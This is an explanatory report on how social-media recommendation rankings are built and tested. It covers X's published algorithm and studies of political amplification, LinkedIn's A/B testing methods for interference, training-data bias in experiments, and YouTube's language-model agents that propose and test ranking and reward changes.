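X's May update had already listed components that load data on mutual followers. Both statements can be correct if the system fetched the data but the scoring formula did not use it. A reader of the May notes could easily have concluded that X was already favouring friends.

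Bier's reason for the change was a complaint about the product. He may also have had test results, and X may have tried adding 5 or 30 before choosing 15. The code shows the value X chose, but not whether X tested it.

### Whether the code matches the live system

Before the August release, X let outside researchers train and run Phoenix's scoring system, according to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026). This is good evidence that the code works, but it doesn't show that X's servers run the same code, and a Phoenix trained on other data would rank posts differently from the live one. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that in July Musk promised a stronger check, in which third parties would confirm that the running system matched the public code.

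In an interview quoted by Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, X's vice president of product, Keith Coleman, also said that engineers would consider changes submitted by the public. A contributor could check that a change runs without errors, but only X can test it on users, so X would still decide what counts as an improvement.

### Counting Elon Musk's posts

The code Twitter released in 2023 included labels for posts by Democrats, Republicans, "power users" and Elon Musk, which gave outsiders a brief look at how the company tested changes. Twitter's engineers said the labels were used only to gather statistics and did not affect ranking. Musk said he had not known about them and found them weird, and the company removed the labelling code.

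Critics were suspicious partly because Platformer had reported in February 2023 that engineers artificially boosted Musk's posts after his post about the Super Bowl got fewer views than one by President Biden. CSMaP pointed out that Twitter fed the figures for Musk's posts into its experimentation platform, which runs its A/B tests. Critics inferred that engineers checked whether a change would reduce his reach before launching it.

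The company's explanation and the critics' inference can both be true. Suppose a candidate model raises likes by 0.3% but shows Musk's posts 5% less often. The label has no weight in the formula, so it does not affect how the formula ranks any post. But if a reviewer rejects the candidate because of the 5% drop, the label has affected which model ranks everyone's feed. Over many launches, such decisions would favour Musk's posts even though no line of code promotes them.

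No public evidence shows that anyone rejected a change for this reason. Twitter could also have had a legitimate use for the party labels, since a company that wants to avoid favouring one party has to count how often it shows each. Such a count could help check for bias or protect the owner, depending on what reviewers do when it changes. It is harder to think of an innocent reason to track Musk's posts, though engineers may simply have wanted to catch faults that their employer would notice.

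### Twitter's holdout and the political right

When Twitter introduced its personalised feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on a chronological one. This holdout group included nearly two million daily active accounts. *Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter*, a 2022 paper by Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, a team of Twitter staff and academics, uses data from 2020 to compare the group with a random sample of users who had the personalised feed.

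They measured how much further a group of posts travelled with personalisation:

amplification = (share of personalised users reached / share of holdout users reached) − 1

If a party's posts reached 3% of the holdout and 4.5% of the other group, for example, its amplification would be 50%. In six of the seven countries studied, all but Germany, the mainstream right had higher amplification than the mainstream left. In Canada the figures were 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals, and in the UK 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. The researchers found no evidence that personalisation favoured the far left or far right over moderate parties.

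Random assignment makes this strong evidence that the ranking caused the difference in reach, but it does not show which part of the ranking was responsible. The models may have predicted more engagement with right-wing posts because those posts did attract more engagement, from supporters or from angry opponents. Like Facebook's tests of MSI, the holdout cannot show how the ranking affected what people posted.

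Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* (2026), a comment from a German media research institute, makes the same point about Phoenix. It argues that a model that has learned that anger draws attention can favour populists without being instructed to. If that is right, searching the code for a political rule would turn up nothing, and the trained parameters and training data would matter more. The comment argues for this mechanism but does not measure it in Phoenix.

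*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, by Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, studied users' feeds after Musk bought Twitter but before it was renamed X, and again found that right-leaning accounts reached wider audiences. Musk can't have caused the tilt in 2020, before he owned the company, though he may have added to it later.

### What users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports how users rated posts from their own Twitter feeds. The researchers recruited 806 users in February 2023, weeks before Twitter published its weights. For each user, a browser extension collected the top ten posts from the personalised feed and the ten newest from accounts the user followed. Participants rated all of these posts individually, so they didn't have to rely on memory or a general opinion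 of Twitter.

Of the political posts that the algorithm selected, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological feed. Hostility towards the other political side appeared in 46% of the algorithm's political posts and 38% of the chronological feed's. Participants slightly preferred the algorithm's posts overall, but they did not prefer its political posts, which made them feel worse about the other side.

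The published formula helps explain this. An angry reply earned a post the same 13.5 points as a friendly one, so a post that provoked a quarrel could score very well. The negative weights lowered such a post's score only if viewers were likely to report it or ask to see fewer posts like it. Milli and colleagues compared whole feeds, however, and did not test individual weights.

They also re-sorted each person's posts by what the person said they wanted to see. This reduced anger and hostility, but it may also have reinforced echo chambers, because people rated posts from their own side more highly. A company that ranked posts by survey answers instead of engagement would therefore still need a metric for how much it was reinforcing echo chambers.

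### Experiments on X's feed

*The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether X's feed changes people's views, which ratings can't show. In 2023, the researchers randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active US users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. They did this without X's help by asking participants to use their assigned feed, since anyone can switch between the two in the app.

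Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm increased engagement and moved political opinions to the right. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans stress, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, favourably. Switching in either direction had no significant effect on party identification or on hostility between the parties.

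Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on opinions. People on the algorithmic feed had begun to follow conservative activists, and they still saw those accounts after moving to the chronological feed. An experiment that only turned the algorithm off could therefore miss its earlier influence, which may help explain why the 2020 study on Meta's platforms found no political effects.

Because of this asymmetry, a company that tests a new ranking on 1% of users and then withdraws it may not return those users to where they started. X's own A/B test of such a change would have shown a gain in engagement, but nobody would have noticed the shift in opinions without a survey.

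*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a browser extension reordered the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days before the 2024 US election. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or anti-democratic attitudes, and the extension moved those posts down for some participants and up for others. Participants' feelings towards the other party became about two points warmer on a 100-point scale when the posts were moved down, and about two points colder when they were moved up.

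Gauthier and colleagues found no significant change in hostility between the parties when users switched feeds, which changes many things at once. This doesn't contradict the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, who picked the posts most likely to affect hostility. Their experiment shows that a ranking can influence hostility, but not how much X's ranking does.

The data in all of these studies predate the 2026 releases, so the evidence on the feed's effects concerns older rankings than the one in the most detailed public code.

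### What launch records would add

The August code shows that X gives positive weight to viewing time and discounts posts from accounts a user doesn't follow. It also shows how much one author can dominate a feed. A reader can check the code for a hand-written rule that promotes a particular person or party, but not finding one would not rule out bias in the trained parameters or the withheld systems.

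The published code does not show which goals guide X's choice of ranking. In 2023, Twitter said it used the scoring formula to improve platform metrics, but it did not name them. To find out which metrics matter, an outsider would need records from a sample of launches showing which versions X tested, which metrics changed, which limits no version could cross and why X made each final decision.

Records of rejected candidates would be the most useful. Comparing successive releases shows which changes X kept, but a version that users liked and X rejected because it reduced visits would not appear in any repository. For the mutual-follow tweak, the records could show whether X tried a similar bonus for posts that friends merely enjoy, and how that affected visits.

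## LinkedIn: experiments in which users affect one another

An A/B test can favour the wrong model even if it covers millions of people and nobody misreads the results. LinkedIn faced this problem with its recommendations of people to connect with. When LinkedIn changes the ranking for one member, other members get more or fewer invitations, and some of them visit the site as a result. This is an example of interference, where one user's treatment changes another user's outcome. A launch reviewer needs to know what would happen if everyone had the candidate model instead of the baseline, but with interference, both groups in the test are affected by both models.

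### Two viewers and two recommended members

An ordinary A/B test works well for the people who see the recommendations, because each viewer's list comes from only one model. But the people recommended appear in many lists, some from the candidate model and some from the baseline. According to *A/B Testing for Recommender Systems in a Two-sided Marketplace* (Nandy, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021), the people recommended often outnumber the viewers whom a change affects.

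Suppose LinkedIn recommends one person to each of two viewers. The baseline model recommends Ana, who has many connections, to both. The candidate model recommends Ana to viewer 1 and Ben to viewer 2. Viewers always invite Ana but invite Ben 80% of the time, and anyone who gets at least one invitation visits the site once.

| | Viewer 1 sees | Viewer 2 sees | Recommended members who visit, on average |
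|---|---|---|---|
| Both viewers have the baseline | Ana | Ana | 1 |
| Both viewers have the candidate | Ana | Ben | 1.8 |
| Test with viewer 2 on the candidate | Ana | Ben | 1.8 |
| Test with viewer 1 on the candidate | Ana | Ana | 1 |

The test scores each viewer by whether they invited someone who then visited. The viewer with the baseline always scores 1. The viewer with the candidate scores 1 if that is viewer 1 and 0.8 if it is viewer 2, an average of 0.9. The test therefore shows a 10% loss, although launching the candidate would bring in 80% more members. The result is misleading because the test gives full credit for both invitations to Ana, who would have visited after one.

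LinkedIn could instead split the recommended members randomly into two halves, score each half with a different model and sort everyone by score. But if the candidate model only gave everyone higher scores, its half would move up the list and get more invitations at the other half's expense. After a launch, all scores would be higher and the order would not change.

### How UniCoRn mixes two rankings

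UniCoRn ("Unifying Counterfactual Rankings"), a method by Nandy and colleagues, also randomises the recommended members but combines the models' rankings instead of their scores. A setting α, between 0 and 1, controls how thoroughly it mixes the rankings.

1. Before the test, LinkedIn randomly assigns each recommended member to a baseline group or a candidate group.
2. When a viewer opens the page, the baseline model ranks all the people it could recommend.
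3. The system marks the positions of everyone in the candidate group and of a random share α of the baseline group. All other members keep their positions.
4. Both models rank the members in the marked positions, and each member takes the rank from their own group's model.
5. The system refills the marked positions in the order of these ranks and breaks ties at random.

Nandy and colleagues illustrate this with eight members whom the candidate model ranks in the reverse of the baseline's order. Members 1 to 4 are in the baseline group. A member's ideal position is the one they would have if their group's model ranked everybody. In this example, ties go to the candidate group.

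| Member (numbered by baseline rank) | Group | Ideal position | Position with α = 0 | Position with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Baseline | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Baseline | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | Baseline | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | Baseline | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | Candidate | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| 6 | Candidate | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| 7 | Candidate | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 8 | Candidate | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Each of the top four positions is the ideal position for two members, so no list can put everyone in their ideal position. With α at 0, members of the candidate group only swap positions with one another, and the average squared distance from the ideal position is 8. With α at 1, both groups compromise and the average is 5.5. Nandy and colleagues prove that, with random groups, no other design has a lower expected squared distance than UniCoRn with α at 1.

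LinkedIn then compares the two groups of recommended members on an outcome such as visits. Because the groups are random, each gets about the same mix of high and low positions, so the candidate can't score higher by taking positions from the baseline group. It can only score higher by distributing its own group's positions better, for example by giving fewer to people like Ana, who would have visited anyway, and more to people like Ben.

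The method costs extra computation because some members need scores from both models. If c₀ and c₁ are the costs of scoring everyone with the baseline and the candidate, and p₀ and p₁ are the shares of recommended members in each group, the total is

cost = c₀ + (αp₀ + p₁)c₁

If the models need equal computation and a tenth of members are in the candidate group, scoring takes 10% more computation than usual when α is 0 and twice as much when α is 1. In simulations with that split, an α of 0.2, which takes 28% more computation than usual, gave estimates about as good as an α of 1.

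UniCoRn doesn't require LinkedIn to know in advance who might see whom, or how the effect of an invitation spreads, but it measures only effects that come from members' positions. If the candidate made viewers spend longer on the page and invite more people from both groups, the comparison would miss the gain. The proof is also about positions, and extending it to the accuracy of the estimated effect on visits requires further assumptions.

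### What LinkedIn measured

LinkedIn used the method in a system that makes billions of connection recommendations a day. It set α to 0 to keep the page fast, and showed the mixed ranking to 40% of viewers.

One test changed the retrieval stage. The baseline selected people by the number of connections they shared with the viewer, which favours those with large networks. The new version used the fraction of each person's connections that were shared with the viewer. The number of recommended members who visited in a week rose by 0.51%, and their total visits rose by 0.57%. In another test, the late ranker favoured people who were likely to visit if invited, and the same metrics rose by 0.13% and 0.11%. All four results were statistically significant (p < 0.001).

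These figures underestimate the effect of a launch, because 60% of viewers did not have the mixed ranking. The 0.51% gain would become about 1.3% if the effect grew in proportion to the share of viewers, but the effect might grow more slowly if people respond less to each additional invitation. LinkedIn could not check the estimates against the true effect. Nandy and colleagues cite indirect support from a test on viewers, in which those with the candidate tended to send invitations to more people.

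Whom LinkedIn randomises also affects which models it launches. A test on viewers favours models that get people to send invitations, while a test on recommended members favours models that bring people back to the site. If LinkedIn had tested the new late ranker only on viewers, it could have rejected a model that did what its engineers intended.

### An earlier design for dense networks

A common way to limit interference is to divide a network into clusters of people who mostly interact with each other and give everyone in a cluster the same version. In a dense network, where people have many connections, few clusters are isolated enough for this to work. *A/B Testing in Dense Large-Scale Networks* (Nandy, Basu and colleagues, 2019), a paper by LinkedIn researchers, proposes an alternative called OASIS and describes a trial of it on the newsfeed.

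OASIS is designed to give each creator in the test the audience they would have after a launch. Suppose a creator's posts would get 80 views if everyone had the baseline and 100 if everyone had the candidate. If 5% of the audience has the candidate, the creator gets about 81 views. OASIS makes up the missing 19 by showing the posts more often to an additional set of viewers. Creators compete for the same viewers, so an optimisation program gets as close as possible to everyone's target, and statistical weighting corrects for the remaining differences.

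OASIS assumes that creators respond only to their total exposure. LinkedIn gave all viewers equal weight, so a view from a stranger could replace one from a close colleague. OASIS also needs estimates of how often each viewer sees each creator. LinkedIn spent a week collecting them, then ran the main test for three weeks and updated the design twice a week. UniCoRn avoids this preparation but has to compute extra scores for every request.

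With the candidate feed, 0.52% more members liked, commented or shared each day, and 1.34% more received at least one such response. The number who gave responses to, or received them from, at least five members rose by 1.14%. LinkedIn also compared members who had one feed or the other but no correction to their audience, as in an ordinary A/B test, and found no significant difference on these metrics. Nandy and colleagues see the contrast between the two results as a sign of interference. It is suggestive, but one comparison can be significant and another not even when the true effects are the same, and the 0.52% gain was only just significant (p = 0.041).

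In their simulations, OASIS did much better than the cluster method in some dense networks. In one setting with an average of 120 connections per person, the cluster method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect in only 59% of runs, compared with 94% for OASIS. In later simulations by UniCoRn's own developers, UniCoRn did better than a simplified version of OASIS. In *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, Si (2023) describes merging the rankings of both models, the approach behind UniCoRn, as "widely implemented in the industry", but gives no figures.

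### Models that train on each other's data

Interference can occur even if users never interact. During a test, a platform usually records the behaviour of both groups in one log and keeps training both models on all of it. *BAFF* (2026), a paper on advertising auctions, calls this standard practice. Each model then learns from reactions to items that it would not have shown. The resulting error is called symbiosis bias, a term from *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023).

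Brennan and colleagues looked for this bias in a recommender system with millions of users. The platform assigned each country either the baseline model or a candidate that promoted recently published content. Among the baseline countries, viewing of recent content increased more in those that had previously watched much the same content as the candidate countries. This is probably because the candidate's users produced data about new content, and the baseline learned from that data which new content to recommend. Brennan and colleagues caution that this before-and-after comparison is not fully rigorous.

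If the baseline group gets part of the candidate's benefit, the test underestimates the effect. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) makes this argument about its own field experiment. Li, Wang and Wang (2025) show in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* that shared data can also reverse the result. Whether it does depends on how much each model explores, or how often it shows items whose appeal is still uncertain.

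Suppose viewers like video X 10% of the time and video Y 12% of the time. The baseline picks one at random in 10% of cases and otherwise shows the one with the better record. Once it has enough data, it shows X 5% of the time, and viewers like 11.9% of what they see. The candidate always shows the video with the better record. If Y is unlucky in its first few showings, the candidate may never show it again. If this happened in 30% of such pairs, the candidate on its own would average 11.4%.

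In a test with shared data, the baseline keeps showing both videos. The candidate soon learns from the baseline's data that Y is better, and reaches 12% without ever showing X. It wins the test by 0.1 percentage points, but launching it would reduce likes by 0.5 points. So the model that wins a test may not be the one that would do best if everyone had it.

Li and colleagues prove a general version of this result in terms of regret, the total shortfall compared with always showing the best item. If a model that never explores runs alone, its regret grows in proportion to the number of showings. If it shares data with a model that explores, its expected regret stays below a constant, and the test wrongly favours it. When the worse model explores too much, the test still favours the better model in expectation.

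Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, expect small tests to be biased against the candidate more often than not. The two researchers, who work at the gaming platform Roblox, define the bias as

bias(ρ) = τ_test(ρ) − τ*

where τ_test(ρ) is the difference between the groups when a share ρ of users has the candidate, and τ* is the effect of giving it to everyone. When ρ is small, most training data comes from the baseline's users. Items that the candidate promotes reach too few people to become popular, and creators have as little reason to adapt as publishers had during Facebook's small MSI tests.

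Zheng and Zhao report that a new thumbnail format made no significant difference in tests before either of its two launches, but that metrics rose after both. They also report that changes to ranking objectives brought larger gains after launch than in tests. They give no figures, and something else may have changed at the same time. Still, chance would tend to make gains smaller after launch than in tests, because changes with lucky test results are more likely to be launched.

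### Separating the data

One remedy is to train each model only on data from its own group. Si compared this with three other approaches in a simulation with 1.28 million users. The simulated app ranks videos by predicted viewing time plus a weighted chance of finishing the video. The candidate lowers the weight on finishing from 10 to 9, which favours long videos. The table gives the average error in the estimated effect on the share of short videos, in percentage points. Its last column shows how often each approach falsely detects a difference between two identical versions, which should be the usual 5%.

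| Training during the test | Error with half of users on the candidate | Error with a fifth on the candidate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models use all data | +1.8 | +1.7 | 4% |
| No training | +1.1 | +1.3 | 6% |
| Each model uses its own group's data | −0.3 | −1.9 | 94% |
| Weighted training | +0.2 | +0.2 | 45% |

Separating the data worked well when the groups were the same size, but when a fifth of users got the candidate model, it was about as inaccurate as sharing the data. The smaller group is at a disadvantage because its model has less data to learn from and so makes worse predictions. The false alarms are a more serious problem. They arise because two copies of a model trained on different people's behaviour make different predictions, and the usual statistics don't allow for this.

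Si proposes weighted training, in which an additional model estimates the probability that each record came from the candidate group. Suppose half of users have the candidate and 60% of the records for one kind of video come from them. Every record for that kind of video then gets a weight of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 for training the candidate and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for training the baseline, so both models can learn from all the data. This method had the smallest errors, but it too produced many false alarms, and the platform still has to train two full models plus the one that sets the weights.

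Brennan and colleagues simulated two other designs, and both reduced the bias. One assigns whole clusters of users to a version. The other divides the videos or posts as well as the users, so that neither group sees the other's content. Dividing the content worked best in their main comparison, but it leaves each model with less data and fewer items to recommend. Assigning clusters worked least well and made the estimates less precise, though it did not leave the models short of data.

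A platform could also switch all its users back and forth between the versions. Two groups would then never share data at the same time, but a recommendation from one period may lead to a purchase in the next. Switching everyone would also expose many people to an untested model.

Li and colleagues suggest an easier check that uses the gradual rollout most platforms already do. If overall performance gets worse as more users receive the apparent winner, that model was probably the wrong choice. In the example of the two videos, this could happen as fewer users remain on the model that tries both. Zheng and Zhao recommend including a stage where each version has half the users, because a benefit that depends on scale should have grown by then.

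There is little public evidence on how often platforms separate their data. Brennan and colleagues cite work on feedback between experimental groups from Microsoft, Netflix, Google, Meta, LinkedIn and Tencent, so large companies know about the problem. But Zheng and Zhao write that separation can be "prohibitively expensive", and Li and colleagues think it doesn't scale for companies that run many tests in parallel, because every test would need its own data and models. These objections and the description of standard practice in *BAFF* suggest that most tests still share data.

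### Changes in who stays

A short test can also pick the wrong model with no interference at all, if the model gradually changes who uses the service. Ma (2024), in *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*, shows this with a theoretical model. Users differ in a trait that the system can see and in a hidden one, their loyalty. The system can tell apart only two segments, one that it serves well and one that it serves poorly. In each period, a user's chance of leaving for good is

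P(leave) = (1 − q)(1 − e)

where q is the quality of the recommendations for that user's segment and e is the user's loyalty, either 0.75 or 0.25.

In Ma's main example, new users are split equally among the four combinations of segment and loyalty. Suppose 1,000 people join each period, 250 of each type. With the baseline, q is 0.75 for the well-served segment and 0.25 for the other. Loyal users in the well-served segment have a 6.25% chance of leaving each period, so their number settles at 250/0.0625 = 4,000, where departures equal arrivals. The same calculation for the other types gives about 7,110 users in total. The candidate slightly lowers quality for the well-served segment and raises it a lot for the other.

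| | Quality, baseline → candidate | Users before the test | Departures in one period, baseline → candidate | Users in the long run with the candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-served segment | 0.75 → 0.70 | 5,330 | 500 → 594 | 4,490 |
| Poorly served segment | 0.25 → 0.44 | 1,780 | 500 → 375 | 2,370 |
| Everyone | 0.625 → 0.637 | 7,110 | 1,000 → 969 | 6,860 |

A one-period test favours the candidate on both metrics, because average quality rises and fewer people leave. But in the long run the service loses 3.5% of its users, and average quality drops to 0.611 because the well-served segment is a smaller share of the total. With the baseline, well-served users stay for an average of almost 11 periods and the others for less than 4, so the service loses much more future use when a well-served user leaves. In Ma's simulation, the number of users stays above its original level until the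 seventh period, so if a period were a month, the candidate would still look better after half a year.

A longer test would help, but in this example the company could predict the decline from one period's data by looking at each segment separately. The candidate raises the departure rate in the well-served segment from 9.4% to 11.1%. Dividing the 500 people who join the segment each period by the new rate gives a long-run population of about 4,490. The prediction depends on choosing the right segments and on a steady flow of new users.

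Ma, who works at the review site Yelp, offers no data on how often this happens. The conditions are fairly narrow, since both metrics mislead only when the percentage gain in quality for the poorly served segment is more than nine times the percentage loss for the other. The model also assumes that people are free to leave, so it does not fit a service with no real alternative. A platform that keeps launching changes may never reach the long run the model describes, and Ma leaves open whether a series of short-term gains could hide the decline indefinitely.

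## YouTube: language-model agents that propose and test ranking changes

At YouTube, which Google owns, agents now do much of the work of devising ranking changes and choosing which ones to test. Agents are programs in which a language model plans steps and carries them out with software tools. At Facebook and LinkedIn, people did this work. YouTube's agents write new versions of a ranking model, train them and test them on users. They can also rewrite the reward, the quantity the model learns to predict and maximise. Before YouTube used agents, its staff had changed the aim of its recommendations several times.

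### From clicks to satisfaction

Until March 2012, YouTube chose recommendations by the number of clicks a video received. In *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012), YouTube compared this to recommending a television show because many people had briefly flipped to it, and announced that time watched would become the leading indicator. YouTube later said that views immediately dropped by 20%. It told creators that it was optimising for longer viewing sessions, not just the next video, and set a goal of more than a billion hours of viewing a day by 2016.

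But people sometimes regret the time they spend watching, so YouTube began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It counts only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". A model predicts the rating when a viewer doesn't give one. Arab News describes an update that used this kind of measure to promote videos that people would rank among the best they had watched recently.

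In February 2026, YouTube's vice-president of engineering, Cristos Goodrow, told a Los Angeles jury that the site was "not designed to maximise time" but to give people the most value. According to The Straits Times' *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value, not addiction*, the opposing lawyer confronted him with the billion-hour goal and with company documents that treated engagement as a priority. The jury found YouTube and Meta negligent, and ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that both companies have appealed.

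### How survey answers enter a reward

*Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes how Google built user satisfaction into the reward for a recommender on a large, unnamed platform. Only about 2% of users responded to the platform's surveys. Their responses showed that viewers who finished the same proportion of an item could differ widely in satisfaction, and a model rewarded only for engagement would learn to optimize only for engagement.

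The researchers trained a model to predict the chance p that a user would find an item satisfying, and used it to adjust the reward:

reward = engagement × p if p is above 0.75, and 0 otherwise

If engagement is minutes watched, for example, a 10-minute view with a 90% chance of satisfaction earns 9 points, while a 40-minute view with a 70% chance earns nothing. Multiplying by p without the cut-off reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly increase satisfying engagement. In a test of more than a month on a retrieval model, the reward with the cut-off raised satisfying engagement by 0.23% and reduced unsatisfying engagement by 0.93%, compared with a reward based on engagement alone.

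YouTube later used a similar measure in the late stage of ranking. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a small neural network that replaced the hand-designed scoring formula, first on the watch page (where recommendations appear beside a video) and then on the home page and in Shorts. The network's main reward is people's satisfaction with the videos they watch, and other aims act as constraints. Engineers still used live experiments to tune the reward's settings, such as the strength of the constraints. The agents extend this work from adjusting numbers in the reward to changing its formula.

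### Two levels of optimisation

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, divide the improvement of a ranking model into two levels. At the lower level, a computer trains the model:

θ*(Φ) = arg min over θ of L(D; θ, Φ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, D for the recorded data and L for the proxy loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the reward. Φ is the configuration, which stays fixed during training and includes the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), the architecture (the network's structure) and the definition of the reward. θ*(Φ) is the trained model that a given configuration produces.

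At the upper level, the agents or engineers look for the configuration whose trained model does best with users:

Φ* = arg max over Φ of M(θ*(Φ)), subject to G(Φ) ≤ C

M stands for the north-star metrics, G for system-level costs such as training, and C for the limit on those costs. Wang and colleagues put guardrails against harm to other metrics in the written instructions for the agent that chooses live tests, not in the formal constraint. One example instruction is to keep an unnamed "Metric#3" from rising by more than 1%.

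In an invented example, three candidate models use the same reward definition, so their losses can be compared. Under the guardrail, reports of abusive videos may rise by at most 1%.

| Model | Offline loss | Change in north-star metric | Change in reports | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.410 | 0.00% | +0.2% | Rejected, no gain |
| B | 0.415 | +0.05% | +1.4% | Rejected, breaches the guardrail |
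| C | 0.420 | +0.03% | +0.6% | Launched |

C launches even though A predicts the reward better and B has a larger live gain. With a limit of 1.5% and the same models, losses and north-star metric, B would launch instead. If the platform tested only the two candidates with the lowest losses, C would never reach users. The offline stage therefore affects which model launches, even if launch decisions depend only on live results.

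### The offline and online agents

YouTube uses two agents, both based mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model. They share an "experiment journal", which records every configuration they have tried, its offline score and any live results.

The offline agent starts a new run each day and wakes every five minutes. It proposes changes, starts training jobs and scores the results. Its prompt contains the current configuration and the history from the journal, with the best offline results first. The history also includes live results, so the agent can avoid changes that look good offline but have failed with users.

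Once a day, the online agent ranks the most promising configurations in the journal and shortlists a fixed number of them. The system trains any that are new to the shortlist and gives them live traffic. Configurations already in a test continue if they are still on the shortlist. Otherwise, they lose their traffic and machines. The agent then adds the latest live metrics to the journal for the next round.

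Each proposal contains a short explanation and a "delta", which is just the part of the configuration that changes. When the language model wrote out the whole configuration, it left out parameters or made syntax errors. Deltas are also short enough for a prompt to include about 100 past attempts. Without further instructions, the agent tended to make tiny adjustments, such as trying a learning rate of 0.1 and then 0.11. Its prompt now specifies how many proposals to make in each of three categories: exploration, exploitation and innovation.

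The offline agent uses three personas, each with its own instructions and tools. A single persona with access to the whole codebase began to produce false information once its prompt reached about 400,000 tokens.

| Persona | What it changes | How it scores a candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer | The training procedure and settings such as the learning rate | Offline loss |
| Architecture | The structure of the network, including newly written code | Offline loss |
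| Reward | The definition of what the model learns to predict | A separate measure, such as how well predictions match long watches |

A typical proposal changes about ten lines in a model definition of about a thousand. That is also the usual size of an engineer's change.

Wang and colleagues tested which parts of this design help the optimizer persona find a lower loss. They ran each version six times, with 70 ideas per run, and put the results on a standardised scale where lower is better. The full version scored −0.84 (95% interval −1.70 to −0.01). Scores were clearly worse without any history (1.05, interval 0.94 to 1.16) and with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.85, interval 0.66 to 1.05). Wang and colleagues also call it critical to tell the language model that it is an expert engineer, but the version without this instruction scored −0.52 (−1.43 to 0.38). This interval overlaps the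 full version's so much that the test gives little support for that claim.

### Why losses under different rewards are not comparable

The optimizer and architecture personas can rank their candidates by loss because every candidate predicts the same reward. The reward persona changes what the model predicts, so loss is not a fair way to compare its candidates. Wang and colleagues point out that a model trained to predict only clicks will have a lower loss than one trained to predict clicks and satisfaction, because its task is easier.

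If the reward were 1 for every video, for example, the model could always predict 1 and have a loss of zero, but it would have no basis for ranking the videos. Losses also depend on units, as weights do. If a model predicts 8 minutes of viewing and the person watches for 10, the squared error is 4 in minutes but about 0.001 in hours. An agent that compared rewards by loss could switch from minutes to hours and count the lower loss as an improvement, even though the system was no better.

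The reward persona therefore starts by querying the logs for patterns, such as whether videos that people share also have longer watch times. It then proposes a reward based on these patterns, trains a model with it and measures how well the model's predictions match desirable behaviour. One measure is the correlation with long watches, which are views that exceed a certain duration. Others concern whether people return to the service or watch similar content again.

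A pattern in the logs may not reliably predict what a new reward will do. For example, people may share videos they already enjoy, in which case showing more shareable videos would not make anyone watch longer. YouTube notes that some people share everything they watch, including videos they rate one or two stars.

The scoring measure also favours some rewards over others. Suppose one reward produces predictions that match long watches, and another produces predictions that match high survey ratings. If the persona scores candidates by long watches, it will rank the first higher, and the second may never get a live test. Wang and colleagues describe the system's ultimate goal as long-term satisfaction, but the reward persona's objective is to find signals that predict engagement. Survey answers are among the roughly 100 signals and combinations the persona can consider, so satisfaction may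 still enter the reward.

### The reward that an agent rewrote

The reward persona made one change that Wang and colleagues show in outline. The original reward was

(factor A + factor B) × expression C

and the new one is

new factor × (factor A + factor B) × expression C

The published code omits the names and values of the signals. With letters in place of the missing parts, the new factor appears to have this form:

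new factor = max(m, 1 − max(0, x) / s)

Wang and colleagues say only that the new signal indicates whether the user is actively engaging with content on the site. In the formula, if s is positive and m is between 0 and 1, the factor equals 1 when x is zero or missing and falls as x rises until it reaches m. The factor can therefore only reduce the reward, so x probably measures some form of inactivity.

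Suppose, for illustration, that x is the number of minutes since the viewer last touched the screen, s is 60 and m is 0.2. A view worth 10 points under the old reward still earns 10 if the viewer has just tapped the screen, but it earns 5 after 30 minutes and 2 after 48 minutes or more. A model trained on this reward would rank videos that people actively choose above those that keep playing after the viewer falls asleep. It would also rank long concerts lower for someone who enjoys them while cooking. The same line of code causes both effects, and its author may not have considered either.

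The agents also tuned four numerical settings in the existing reward, this time using only live tests. In two weeks, the online agent found settings that improved both of YouTube's main metrics for this model, after engineers had spent several months looking for such settings without success. But with no offline measure to screen settings first, the only way to identify weak ones was to show their results to users.

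### What the live tests found

The table lists the nine changes that Wang and colleagues report, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. They distinguish a YouTube-level metric from a surface-level metric, which covers the part of the site where the model is used, but they don't name either metric.

| Change | YouTube-level metric | Surface-level metric |
|---|---|---|
| **Primary surface** | | |
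| New optimizer (RMSprop) | +0.06% [+0.03, +0.09] | +0.12% [+0.05, +0.19] |
| Training made 4 times faster | −0.01% [−0.05, +0.03] | +0.06% [−0.02, +0.13] |
| Training made another 2 times faster | +0.01% [−0.03, +0.05] | +0.09% [+0.04, +0.15] |
| Network with a gated path | +0.06% [+0.02, +0.11] | +0.14% [+0.08, +0.21] |
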